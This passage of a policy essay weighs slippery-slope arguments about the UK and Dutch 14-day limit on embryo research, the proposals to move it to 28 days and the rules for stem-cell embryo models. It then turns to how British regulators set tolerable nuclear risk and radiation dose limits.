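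The table applies these mechanisms to embryo research. The examples in the middle column are Volokh's, and several concern the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He thinks the cost-lowering mechanism is fairly plausible in that case, but not the ones based on attitudes, small changes or momentum.

| Mechanism | Volokh's example | Possible counterpart in embryo research |
|---|---|---|
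| Lower costs | A gun register tells police whose homes to search | Laboratories that can reach day 14 need little more to reach day 16 |
| Need for enforcement | A mild marijuana ban leads to a strict one | None obvious, since laboratories have kept to the limit |
| Changed attitudes | People come to see gun ownership as a privilege | People infer from the law that early embryos matter little |
| Tolerance of small changes | Registration seems too minor to fight | An extra two days seems too minor to fight |
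| Political power | Immigrants gain the vote and support more immigration | Researchers and patients' groups come to depend on the work |
| Momentum | Winning on registration helps campaigners win on confiscation | Winning one extension encourages requests for another |
| Cost of administration | Judges tire of a difficult test for obscenity | Officials tire of judging an embryo's stage of development |

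A fixed number of days protects well against the last of these mechanisms because it is easy to apply. It also helps against tolerance of small changes, since Parliament could hardly change such a well-known number unnoticed. But it does not stop the next step from becoming cheaper as laboratories improve.

Volokh adds that a reliable barrier against B can make people more willing to accept A. If the constitution guaranteed a right to own guns, some owners would stop worrying about confiscation and might agree to a register. The 14-day limit similarly reassured people who could tolerate research on very young embryos but feared what might follow. But it is a weaker guarantee than a constitutional right because a later Parliament can change it by an ordinary majority.

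### A fixed number as the answer

The Warnock Report contains several slippery-slope arguments. The three members who opposed all research predicted that doctors would collect more eggs than their patients needed, so the term "spare embryos" would become a euphemism. They thought demand would still exceed supply and scientists would press for permission to create embryos for research. If the law allowed a few drug tests on embryos, companies would ask for more.

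Jefferson thinks that people who also object to the first step should say so openly, rather than rely on predictions about later steps. These three members openly called experiments on spare embryos wrong, and then argued that even if they weren't, the consequences of allowing them would be unacceptable.

Paragraph 11.27 describes a narrower fear that once the law allowed scientists to create embryos for research, they would use more and more embryos for routine and less valid work, whatever the regulators had intended. The four members who accepted research only on spare embryos gave this as one of their reasons for that limit.

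The majority relied on the number of days instead. Some people feared that scientists would keep embryos alive longer and longer, until they could grow a child entirely outside the body. The committee replied that this was a long way off, and that growing an embryo past 14 days would in any case be a crime (report of the Department of Health & Social Security).

When Parliament debated the law in 1990, opponents said the limit would soon be ignored, as they thought had happened with the limits on late abortion. Warnock (2017) answered them with a point from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that an argument from past events needs a close analogy. Urgent human need can justify late abortions in particular cases, but she thought it could not justify keeping an embryo past 14 days. Her argument is a good reason to expect few exceptions to the limit. It gives less reason to expect the limit itself to last,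 since scientists can also appeal to human need, such as the prevention of miscarriage, when they ask Parliament to change the law for everyone.

Warnock concluded that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. If that is right, lawmakers who fear a slope have a reason to choose a precise limit and then leave it alone. But neither that fear nor the ease of counting days is a reason to choose one number over another.

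### Would a longer limit prove the critics right?

Warnock's argument made the limit hard to change, even for people who thought a longer one would do no harm. She saw the value of a few more days and suspected her committee had been too cautious, but she opposed an extension for the time being. She wrote that opponents would say they had always known the slope "would prove itself", and would attack the whole law. She feared that researchers would lose everything they had gained since 1990, and called her own position timid and political rather than scientific.

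Highfield, in *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab?*, reports a similar warning from her near the end of her life. She thought that if Parliament raised the limit to, say, 21 days as soon as scientists could use the extra time, it would stir up the old fears. The public first needed time, she thought, to understand what scientists wanted to do.

Warnock's warning that reopening the limit might lead to a much stricter law is also a causal slippery-slope argument, but in the opposite direction. It needs the same kind of evidence as her opponents' argument. The risk seemed real to someone who had seen the Commons vote for a ban in 1985, but Parliament had since amended the law in 2008 without banning the research.

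Supporters of a longer limit have given three main replies. Sophia McCully argued in 2021 that there is no danger of a slide because the regulations are strict and crossing the limit is illegal. Blackshaw and Rodger answer that an extension is the very slide that opponents predicted. They are right that McCully's reply misses the point, because the law can stop a scientist from going past the limit, but opponents feared that Parliament would move it.

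Simon Fishel, an IVF specialist, dismissed slippery-slope arguments as "scaremongering" because regulators would still assess each project (Progress Educational Trust's *Proposal to extend 14 day limit on human embryo research*). That might reassure people who trust the regulators, but the 14-day rule was partly for people who didn't and wanted a limit that officials could not relax.

According to BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos*, the stem cell scientist Robin Lovell-Badge said in 2016 that a 28-day limit would be as firm as the 14-day limit, "an inflexible barrier" that nobody would change in future. He cannot promise this on behalf of later scientists or Parliaments. A sceptic could also point out that people once described the 14-day limit in much the same terms.

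However, Lovell-Badge gave a reason that does not depend on anyone's promise. He told the *Observer* that scientists can study later stages using material from other sources, such as ectopic pregnancies, in which the embryo implants outside the womb. If so, they would gain much less from going past 28 days than from going past 14, and would have less reason to ask for another extension. This is the best of the replies because Volokh's mechanisms all depend on somebody wanting the next step. It would weaken if scientists later found questions they could answer only by studying a living embryo of five or six weeks.

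Critics also examine the reasons people give for an extension. The Ethos Institute's *Further down the slippery slope* objects to the idea that scientists should be free to do something because it is possible and may bring benefits. That principle sets no limit, since research on older embryos may bring benefits too. Blackshaw and Rodger say the same of McCully's arguments. This is the logical form of the slippery slope argument, and supporters of a 28-day limit can answer it by explaining what changes after day 28 or by saying that they would accept a later limit.

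A single extension would confirm part of what opponents predicted in 1984, that pressure would build against the limit and Parliament would eventually give way. A later limit might still hold, but the extension would change what people expect. The current limit is firm partly because Parliament has never moved it, and a new one would lack that history.

### What has happened since 1990

The members who opposed all research predicted that limits on the time and type of research would erode. We can check this prediction against Britain's 36 years of experience under the 1990 Act.

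| Subject | The 1990 Act | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 14 days, or the primitive streak if earlier | None |
| Purposes of research | Five, concerning infertility, miscarriage, contraception, congenital disease and the detection of genetic abnormalities | Three more from 2001, including the study of serious diseases in general |
| Mixing human and animal sperm and eggs | Only to test or study sperm, and nothing kept past the two-cell stage | From the 2008 Act, research embryos of mixed origin for up to 14 days |
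| Genetic modification of embryos | Forbidden, unless regulations made an exception | From the 2008 Act, permitted in research under licence |
| Transfer of research embryos to a woman | Forbidden | None |

The prediction has proved right about the type of research. David Albert Jones, who wants the law to give embryos more protection, says in *The “special status” of the human embryo in the United Kingdom* that the 2008 Act permitted scientists to create "every conceivable category of embryo" for research. He told the *Observer* in 2016 that Parliament had removed the original bans on hybrid, cloned and genetically modified embryos, and that he would not be surprised if the 14-day limit went too.

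Parliament has not extended the 14-day limit so far. But laboratories could not grow embryos for close to 14 days until 2016, so the first 26 years are almost no evidence of how firm the limit is. The ten years since then are better evidence, because some scientists now want more time and Parliament has not given it to them. Similar pressure did change the original list of permitted research purposes. Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998 and wanted to use them to study diseases such as Parkinson's, which the list did not cover. Ministers and Parliament extended the list within about three years.

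One explanation is that a number is firmer than a list of purposes. Another is that the purposes were easier to change, because the 1990 Act let ministers add to them by regulations, which Parliament could approve with a single vote in each House, whereas changing the time limit requires a new Act. The two-cell limit favours the second explanation, because it was also an exact number, recommended by the Warnock committee, but in 2008 Parliament replaced it with 14 days for research embryos of mixed origin.

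None of this shows that allowing research in 1990 caused the later changes. The discovery of stem cells gave Parliament a new reason to act in 2001, and Parliament might have allowed the work even if it had banned embryo research in 1990. To measure the effect, we would need to know what Britain would have done without the 1990 Act. But some of Volokh's mechanisms probably contributed. By 2001 the country had laboratories, a regulator and a decade of experience, which made the next step cheaper and less alarming.

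The time limit may also have contributed. Every new kind of embryo that Parliament allowed in 2008 was subject to the 14-day limit, so legislators could tell worried voters that the main barrier was still in place. This is how Volokh expects a firm barrier to work. The fixed number may therefore have helped keep the research period from changing while making new purposes and methods easier to accept.

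The causal argument also requires the later steps to be bad, but supporters of the 2001 and 2008 changes saw them as improvements. The science writer Matt Ridley, then a member of the House of Lords, argued that ethical slopes "are not slippery; if anything they are sometimes too sticky". He was defending a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and Parliament permitted it in 2015. Parliament has also added restrictions. In 2001, the year it widened the permitted purposes of embryo research, it banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman and made doing so a crime.

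The fear in paragraph 11.27, that creating embryos would lead to routine and less valid research, is harder to test. Jones reports that by 2008 the regulator had refused only one research licence, which it then granted on appeal. This could mean that officials approve almost anything or, as the government said, that they work with scientists to improve proposals before deciding. Jones's figure of 1.2 million embryos destroyed or discarded by then combines research with fertility treatment, so it cannot show whether research became more routine.

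The Dutch case tests a different prediction more directly. Dutch scientists could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, the limit the four British dissenters had wanted. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, after the lower house had approved the bill by 90 to 59 the previous December (Infobae (2026)). Supporters argued that leftover embryos are already too developed to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation. Opponents warned that the law could open the way to "designer babies".

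The three opponents of all research foresaw this step in 1984, when they said that a supply of spare embryos would not satisfy scientists for long. The fear in paragraph 11.27 was about what happens after a country allows the creation of embryos, so this step does not confirm it. The Dutch law keeps the 14-day limit, forbids anyone to implant the embryos, and leaves in place the bans on reproductive cloning and on genetic changes that children could inherit.

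The Dutch vote also suggests that a complete ban is not always the firmest line. It ended the ban on creating embryos, which was as simple as a rule can be, but left the 14-day limit in place. The ban also blocked research that scientists could already do, whereas the 14-day limit did not for most of its history. The Senate came within two votes of keeping the ban, so the change was not inevitable.

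## Changing the number once it starts to bind

For about three decades, the 14-day limit had almost no effect on what scientists could do. HFEA (2024), a paper by the regulator's staff for its board, says that in 1984 laboratories could keep human embryos alive for up to seven days, half of what the limit allowed. When the Netherlands adopted the same limit in 2002, scientists could still keep them alive for only about a week. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023) concludes that the rule did not really restrict medical research at the time.

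### The 2016 experiments

Two teams reached the limit at almost the same time, one led by Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York and the other by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge. Both had to keep a blastocyst alive after the point at which it would normally implant in the uterus, which Zernicka-Goetz's group had already done with mouse embryos. According to Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*, the teams needed the right chemical environment and a suitable scaffold for the embryo to attach to. The Cambridge group taught its method to Brivanlou's laboratory early on so that a second team could check the results (*Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*).

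Brivanlou's team thawed dozens of embryos and put each in its own dish, where it attached much as it would to a uterus. Embryos grown this way form an amniotic cavity, a first yolk sac and some of the cells of the placenta even without maternal tissue, according to *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models*.

Both teams stopped on day 13. Brivanlou, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, called this one of the toughest decisions of his life. No federal law required him to stop, so his decision is some evidence that scientists will keep to the limit even where it is only a guideline. Zernicka-Goetz had less choice, because British law counts the day of fertilisation as day 1 and she had little or no time before the legal limit.

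It is less clear how much the limit restricted the scientists. The Washington Post's *Scientists double life expectancy for embryos in petri dishes* (2016) said it was impossible to know how long the embryos might have lasted. But the developmental biologist Azim Surani, in the Science Media Centre's *Embryo research hits ethical barrier*, said that the embryos had developed only as far as a normal embryo of day 11 or 12, and that the Rockefeller embryos then collapsed and became disorganised. Both lead scientists doubted that their embryos would survive much past day 14 (PET's *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days*). So although the experiments brought embryos close to the limit, they did not show that scientists could have gone far beyond it.

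Later work with animals is better evidence that the limit now prevents research. According to *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule*, scientists reported in 2019 that they had grown monkey embryos for up to 20 days. HFEA staff note that monkey embryos have now formed a primitive streak and the beginnings of a nervous system in the laboratory. They think it is reasonable to expect that similar methods would work for human embryos.

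Most human embryos still die in culture. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems* reports that an improved three-dimensional method raised the survival rate to 23.4 per cent. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 43 embryos to end up with ten survivors. Experiments lasting twice as long might need many more, which matters to anyone who wants scientists to use as few embryos as possible.

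### Three sets of advice

In *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) called the existing rule a "shining example" of science policy while asking whether to double its limit. According to HFEA, members of Parliament had already noted in 1988 that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 28 days, although it had asked the Warnock committee for 17.

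The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, was the first of three influential bodies to change its advice. Its guidelines had previously prohibited growing embryos beyond 14 days. In 2021 it proposed that specialist reviewers could approve such work if local law allowed it and the public broadly supported it. The reviewers would ask whether the scientific aims justified the extra time and whether the scientists were using as few embryos as possible. The recommendation, which HFEA quotes, replaces a rule with a standard and contains no new number or developmental marker. Each country can decide whether to set a fixed limit as well.

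In October 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands advised the health minister, who had asked whether the limit should change. The council took a gradualist view, and added that important research can outweigh an embryo's claim to protection. It thought that the end of twinning, the start of blood circulation and the start of brain function all had some moral significance, but that none gave a clear limit for research. The only stage at which it was confident research should stop was the beginning of sentience, which comes much later.

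The Council therefore had a wide range of possible limits that were consistent with its view of moral status, and it chose among them by asking what scientists needed to know. The body's axes form and the organs begin to develop between days 14 and 28, but scientists know almost nothing about this period. Studying it could help explain heart defects and conditions such as spina bifida. From day 28, scientists can study tissue from abortions instead. The Council thought a later limit would be harder to justify to the public, and it recommended 28 days, with a national committee still reviewing every project.

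In Britain, an advisory committee of the HFEA agreed in October 2024 that there was a case for a longer limit, but did not agree on what the limit should be. Members mentioned 28 days most often. They also discussed when women usually discover they are pregnant, at around five or six weeks, and when a scan can show a heartbeat, at six or seven weeks. The committee thought Parliament might prefer to let ministers raise the limit in small steps.

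According to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024), a clear majority of members supported changing the law, and the board preferred a single fixed upper limit, agreeing on 28 days. Scientists who wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to meet extra criteria and set the shortest time limit their project needed. The prohibition limit would thus move to day 28, and day 14 would become a trigger for the extra requirements.

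Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak, as the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed at a conference that December (PET (2024)). Otherwise scientists would still have to stop when the streak appeared, even if the law set a higher limit in days.

| Adviser | Scientific benefit | Biological marker | Margin before sentience | Why this number |
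|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Society for Stem Cell Research, 2021 | For each project to show | None | Not given | No number proposed |
| Health Council of the Netherlands, 2023 | Understanding of congenital defects and infertility | None it thought decisive | Long, but no figure given | Abortion tissue is available from day 28 |
| HFEA, 2024 | Understanding of miscarriage, congenital disease and complications of pregnancy | Closing of the neural tube | About 16 weeks, on its own evidence | The same, with the marker and foreign advice in support |

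### Why 28 rather than 21 or 35?

A 21-day limit would let scientists watch the embryo's cells form layers, but would stop them just before much of what they most want to see. The neural folds start to fuse on about day 22, and HFEA staff say that after day 21, when its organs are forming, the embryo is most sensitive to substances that cause birth defects. So for understanding spina bifida, 28 days is clearly better than 21.

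The case against 35 days is weaker because it depends on tissue from abortions and miscarriages being a good substitute for living embryos after day 28. The Health Council acknowledged that this tissue is often damaged, and the HFEA's staff admit that it can't be used to study how the placenta develops. Yet they list pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, among the conditions that longer research might explain, and say it may originate in errors in the placenta between days 14 and 42. If this is one of the main benefits, scientific need supports a limit of about six weeks. Someone could still prefer 28 days because the extra benefits don't justify using older embryos, but that is a moral judgement, separate from the argument about tissue.

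The neural tube doesn't determine the limit either. Some participants in the 2023 public dialogue liked having a clear marker at 28 days, when the tube closes. But the tube starts to close about a week earlier, and the Warnock committee had heard a proposal to set the limit a few days before closure starts. Someone who thinks the neural tube matters therefore has at least as much reason to choose 21 days as 28. The HFEA's advisers also pointed out that nobody knows whether the tube would close the same way in a laboratory.

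To reassure people about sentience, the HFEA's staff said that the relevant cells on day 28 are only precursors of a brain and nervous system. If so, it is hard to see why the closing of the neural tube should matter morally. The marker might still help the public remember the limit, much as the primitive streak did.

The argument from sentience supports all three limits about equally. The staff paper says scientists cannot detect synchronised activity in the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord until about 20 weeks, which is 16 weeks after a 28-day limit and 15 after a 35-day one. The earliest estimate mentioned above is that a fetus may feel pain at 12 weeks. If that is counted in the usual medical way, from the mother's last period, it means about ten weeks after fertilisation, and the margins shrink to six weeks and five. Both are still long enough that a few days would hardly matter.

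The best argument for exactly 28 days is probably that it is close to when other material for research becomes available, and that several advisory bodies have already chosen it. Nine of the 15 members of Norway's Biotechnology Advisory Board favoured 28 days in 2024. They also wanted to allow exemptions beyond 28 days in special cases, which would make the new limit less firm than Britain's has been.

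### The case for keeping 14 days

Some opponents of a longer limit support embryo research but think scientists should make better use of the 14 days they already have. Most discoveries so far have come from the first seven days, and a member of the HFEA's advisory committee suggested that changing the rule was premature until scientists had learned more from the second week. Supporters reply that studying an embryo at day 10 cannot show how the heart forms at day 22. This is a good answer if the aim is to study the heart, but work on the second week might still improve the methods, so that fewer embryos die in later experiments.

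Another worry is that embryos in a dish may not develop normally. Scientists who compared embryos grown in the laboratory for 12 or 13 days with normal ones found some differences in how cell types clustered. Better methods have since reduced this problem, according to HFEA staff. But scientists have little normal human material from days 14 to 28 for comparison, which is why they want to grow embryos to that age. They would have to rely partly on monkeys to judge whether the embryos were normal.

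*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) gives a different reason for caution: the rule's clarity and stability have earned public trust. A 28-day rule would be just as clear but would start without that record of stability.

The HFEA's staff also argued that Britain should not fall behind countries that are considering a change. This is a poor reason for choosing a limit, because it would support 35 days as well as 28 if another country proposed 35. Dutch advisers could also make the same argument about Britain, and each country could then extend its limit because the other might, even if neither thought the extension was right.

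Perhaps the most damaging charge is that a limit which moves when it becomes inconvenient was never a limit. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A limit restrains people only if it sometimes stops them from doing something they want to do.
2. The 14-day limit stopped nobody until about 2016.
3. If Parliament extends it because it now stops scientists, it will have given way at the first real test.
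4. So the limit would turn out to have been a description of what laboratories could do, rather than a restraint on them.

Premise 2 is close to true, but the conclusion is too strong, since scientists have kept to the limit for ten years while some wanted to go further. Even if Parliament moved the limit next year, the current one would have prevented a decade of experiments.

Supporters of an extension can also say that the original decision balanced respect for the embryo against the benefits of research, and that the benefits have changed. In 1984 nobody could grow an embryo for three weeks, so a ban on doing so prevented no research. Now that it does, it makes sense to weigh the two sides again. This reply is more convincing to someone who always thought of the limit as a balance than to people whom politicians reassured by calling it a firm barrier, particularly as the Warnock committee's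 own staff had warned in 1983 that a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for a cut-off. Because the breakthrough was foreseeable, Parliament could have committed in the 1990 Act to reviewing the number when it happened.

A fair test of moving the limit to 28 days is whether the committee would have chosen that number if it had known what scientists could learn from the extra two weeks. If so, the move corrects a decision made with too little information. The evidence is mixed. Warnock came to think that her committee had been too cautious, but only by two or three days. The committee's published reason for the limit was that individual development begins with the primitive streak, and nothing scientists have learned about the usefulness of older embryos affects that.

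The Health Council of the Netherlands said legislators might revisit its proposed limit if the limit again blocked research with a huge potential to prevent disease or treat infertility, or if society's views changed. That follows from its reasoning, because a limit based on what scientists need should change when their needs do. The proposal therefore won't satisfy people who want a limit that scientific need cannot change.

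### Where the proposals stand

Neither the Netherlands nor Britain is close to changing the 14-day limit in law. The Dutch coalition wants to hold a public dialogue first, which it expects to do in 2027, and will respond to the Health Council only after that (PET's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*). The British government left the HFEA's proposals for reform out of its legislative programme for 2026. The regulator's chair called the omission disappointing, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026).

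The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the British rule since 2025. Besides the Citizens' Summit, it has studied the science and the ethics, and a multidisciplinary working group is comparing the policy options. The Council says it aims to give the government evidence about the possible options and what each would involve, not to argue for a particular outcome. *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations*, one of two interim papers from November 2025, deliberately drew no conclusions about policy. The final report and the Summit's findings were due in autumn 2026 and do not appear to be out, so the Council has not yet said which options it thinks are defensible.

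### Embryo models

While advisers were debating 28 days, scientists developed stem-cell-based embryo models, to which a day count barely applies. These structures, grown from stem cells, imitate an early embryo. The stem cells may come from embryos, or scientists may make them from ordinary adult cells. Some models imitate only one part of an embryo, while integrated models also include the other parts and the tissues that support it in the womb. Scientists hope to use the models to study miscarriage and infertility, and to test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy.

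Embryo models have no date of fertilisation because nobody fertilises an egg to make one. Counting from the start of the experiment does not solve the problem, as Hitchcock's example of the assembled stem cells showed. A model may also develop at a different speed from an embryo. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported models that resembled a 14-day-old embryo after eight days. If such a model then developed at a normal rate, a limit of 14 days from the start of the experiment would let it reach the equivalent of about day 20.

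Setting the limit at the primitive streak instead could make it both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It could stop work on a model that forms something like a streak but lacks the tissues it would need to survive. John Aach and colleagues warned in 2017 that scientists might also build models that skip the streak and develop more worrying features, such as the beginnings of a brain. The limit would never apply to those models. Aach and colleagues proposed basing limits directly on the features that cause moral concern.

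The Dutch and British advisers disagree about what to do with integrated embryo models. The Health Council of the Netherlands would treat them as embryos, because nobody can rule out that they could become a person. Scientists would have to stop growing a model when it reached the stage a normal embryo reaches on day 28. The limit would still be stated in days, but it would measure development, so somebody would have to judge what stage the model had reached. Warnock had wanted a day count to avoid arguments of that kind.

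Dutch law has defined an embryo as a cell or group of cells with the potential to develop into a human being. No embryo model has ever developed into a human being, and the obvious way to find out whether one could is to put it in a womb, which almost everyone thinks scientists should not do. Under a government bill, the test would instead be whether a model that developed through the stage at which the primitive streak appears could reasonably be expected to have the same essential functions for further development as an ordinary embryo. PET explains that models without the precursors of a brain, heart or placenta would fail this test and fall under other rules. Those that passed would be subject to the current 14-day limit. The lower house has passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The bill is separate from the law on creating embryos that the Senate approved in November.

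The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 report. It thought regulating embryo models as embryos would be disproportionate and would discourage useful research. It pointed to Australia, where it says a similar interpretation of the law has effectively halted work on models. The Council recommended that Parliament state that models and embryos are legally distinct, and ban certain uses outright, such as implanting a model in a woman or an animal for reproduction. It also recommended that Parliament create a regulatory sandbox, in which officials can try out rules under supervision before making them permanent.

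Much of this disagreement is about how to act when nobody knows what a model could become. The Dutch approach may protect models that don't need it, while the British one might allow scientists to use models that do. The Nuffield Council's ban on implantation prevents the worst outcome, the birth of a child from an experiment, but would not by itself stop a model in a dish from developing the capacity to feel pain. The Council recognises this risk, so its sandbox would have to set a further limit if models became advanced enough.

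Scientists and other groups have drawn up their own rules ahead of legislation. In 2024 the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network, published a voluntary code of practice for British laboratories. Under the code, scientists should justify to an oversight committee how long they will grow their embryo models, and should keep them no longer than the research requires, but there is no common limit in days. The International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its own guidelines in 2025. It dropped the distinction between integrated and non-integrated models, and asked for a scientific reason, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight for every three-dimensional model. It also ruled out putting a model in a womb or growing one in a laboratory until it might be able to survive. The debate about features continues, and *What are the morally relevant features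 of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework that Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed this year.

Embryo models might also make it unnecessary to extend the limit for real embryos. An advisory body to the French Biomedicine Agency argued in 2023 for keeping the limit at 14 days because scientists could instead study models up to the equivalent of day 28. But scientists would first have to show that a day-20 model, for example, behaves like a real day-20 embryo, and HFEA staff say this would require growing real embryos past day 14. Monkey embryos might provide some of the comparison. If they are not similar enough to human embryos, scientists following the French proposal could not check their models' accuracy for most of the period between day 14 and day 28.

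A requirement to use the shortest time the research needs avoids many of the problems with models, since a committee can consider how each one develops. It may also be easier to enforce than it sounds. If a committee approves a project for nine days, an inspector can check the laboratory's records against that limit just as they would against 14. Before approving the project, the committee has the difficult task of deciding whether the scientists need nine days or could manage with six, and it has to rely partly on them for the answer.

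## Numbers based on acceptable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often base limits on estimates of harm, which the 14-day limit did not require. They work out how likely an activity is to kill people, decide how much of that risk is tolerable, and set the limit there. Nuclear power is a good case to study because British regulators published both their numbers and their reasons.

### Tolerable and acceptable risk

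The British numbers followed a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, thought that decisions about risk should be based on public opinion, but that people had too little information to form one. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE published a first version in February 1988. By late July, 24 organisations and individuals had commented on it, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1988), far fewer than the Warnock committee had heard from.

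HSE's revised *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit but want somebody to keep it under control and reduce it where possible. They accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

| Yearly risk of death | Role in the framework | Everyday comparison |
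|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that any large group of workers should face | The riskier jobs in risky industries, such as coalface work |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations | An accident at work in the safest industries |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

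A plant may not ordinarily operate if its risk to workers or the public exceeds the upper limit. If the risk is below one in a million, inspectors do not ask for further improvements. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means paying for every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Like British embryo law, the framework prohibits anything above a fixed limit and applies a case-by-case standard below it.

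HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already tolerated. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a risk above about 1 in 1,000. The public limit had to be lower because people who live near a plant have less choice about the risk, and some are especially vulnerable. HSE thought it should be at least ten times lower, but did not calculate that factor.

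The benchmark of 1 in 100,000 came from Michael Barnes, who ran a later inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point. HSE declined to make it the limit for all industry, but adopted it for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it. The benchmark therefore depends on what engineers can achieve as well as on what people will tolerate.

One objection is that the risks people already take don't show which risks they ought to take. A roofer may accept a dangerous job because the safer ones pay less. Regulators also have a lot of discretion in how they make the comparison. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. Other researchers disputed the figure. If HSE had applied it to the limit for workers, the limit for the public would have been 1 in 1 million instead of 1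 in 10,000.

### From a probability to a cost

To see how the framework leads to a decision, suppose 20,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. On average, the plant would kill 0.2 people a year, or eight over its 40-year working life. For £5 million, the owner could install a filter that halves the risk, preventing four of those deaths.

To compare the two, the owner needs a value for preventing a death. HSE suggested at least £660,000, the figure the Department of Transport then used for road schemes. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not from what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. If 100,000 people would each pay £6.60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £660,000 to prevent one death on average. Studies gave widely varying answers, and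 the department chose a value at the very bottom of the range to avoid too big a change from its previous one.

Preventing four deaths is therefore worth £2.64 million, about half the cost of the filter. But the owner can refuse to install it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by an independent taskforce, people in the industry take this to mean that the cost must be ten times the benefit when the risk is at the upper limit, and equal to the benefit when the risk is at the broadly acceptable level. The table assumes a factor of three for risks in between.

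| Yearly risk per person | Deaths prevented in 40 years | Value | Factor | Most the owner must spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | £26.4 million | 10 | £264 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | £2.64 million | 3 | £7.92 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | £264,000 | 1 | £264,000 |

At 1 in 100,000, the owner has to install the filter. But many economists would give less weight to deaths prevented in later years, as they do with money. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the benefit falls to about £1.53 million. Three times that is £4.58 million, so the owner could refuse. HSE acknowledged that some people object to discounting because they think saving a life later matters as much as saving one now. Measuring the plant could not settle that question, or whether the factor should be three or four.

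The courts never set an exact factor either. HSE explained that neither regulators nor industry wanted one, because of the drawbacks of regulating by "(arbitrary) numbers". The UK government now plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law (*Building our nuclear nation*, 2026).

### Radiation limits

An inspector can measure how much radiation a worker receives, but not the chance that it will kill them, so whoever sets a limit has to estimate how that chance depends on the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, does this for most of the world. Its system requires that any use of radiation do more good than harm, that doses be as low as reasonably achievable, and that nobody exceed a fixed limit.

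The estimate of harm starts from studies comparing cancer rates among people who received different doses of radiation, chiefly survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and patients who had radiation treatment. Many of these doses were far higher than those at work, so for low doses the Commission assumes that no dose is completely safe and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. In its 1990 recommendations, it also set the risk per unit of dose at half that seen at high doses, because experiments suggested that radiation does less damage when it arrives slowly.

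British regulators still use the resulting estimate that each millisievert (mSv, the usual unit of dose) adds 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer. In 1992 HSE could find little or no direct evidence of harm at low doses, but there is more now. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported that cancer deaths among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States rose with dose, even among those with fairly low exposure. Some critics still think that very low doses are harmless.

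Choosing the limit is a further step, and mostly a moral one. For its 1990 recommendations, the Commission compared workers who received 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv every year of their careers. At 50 mSv, the limit at the time, about 8.6 per cent would eventually die from the radiation, which the Commission judged too high. At 20 mSv, about 3.6 per cent would, which it judged just tolerable. But the data would have been equally consistent with a limit of 15 or 25 mSv. For the public it chose 1 mSv a year, partly because people receive about that much from natural radiation other than radon gas.

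The table converts some yearly doses into risks, using the figure of 5 in 100,000.

| Dose | Chance of eventual death from that dose | What the dose represents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | British legal limit for workers |
| 2.7 mSv | 1 in 7,400 | Average yearly dose in Britain from all sources |
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | British legal limit for the public |
| 0.08 mSv | 1 in 250,000 | One transatlantic flight |
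| 0.02 mSv | 1 in a million | Level at which inspectors stop asking for improvements for the public |

The 0.02 mSv target in the last row has caused the most argument. The UK government's review calls it far too cautious because it is less than a hundredth of the radiation the average person receives anyway. That comparison is weaker than it looks, since people can't avoid natural radiation and the target covers only what a power station adds. The review's better argument is that inspectors were supposed to use the number to decide when to stop, but companies treat it as a target they must reach.

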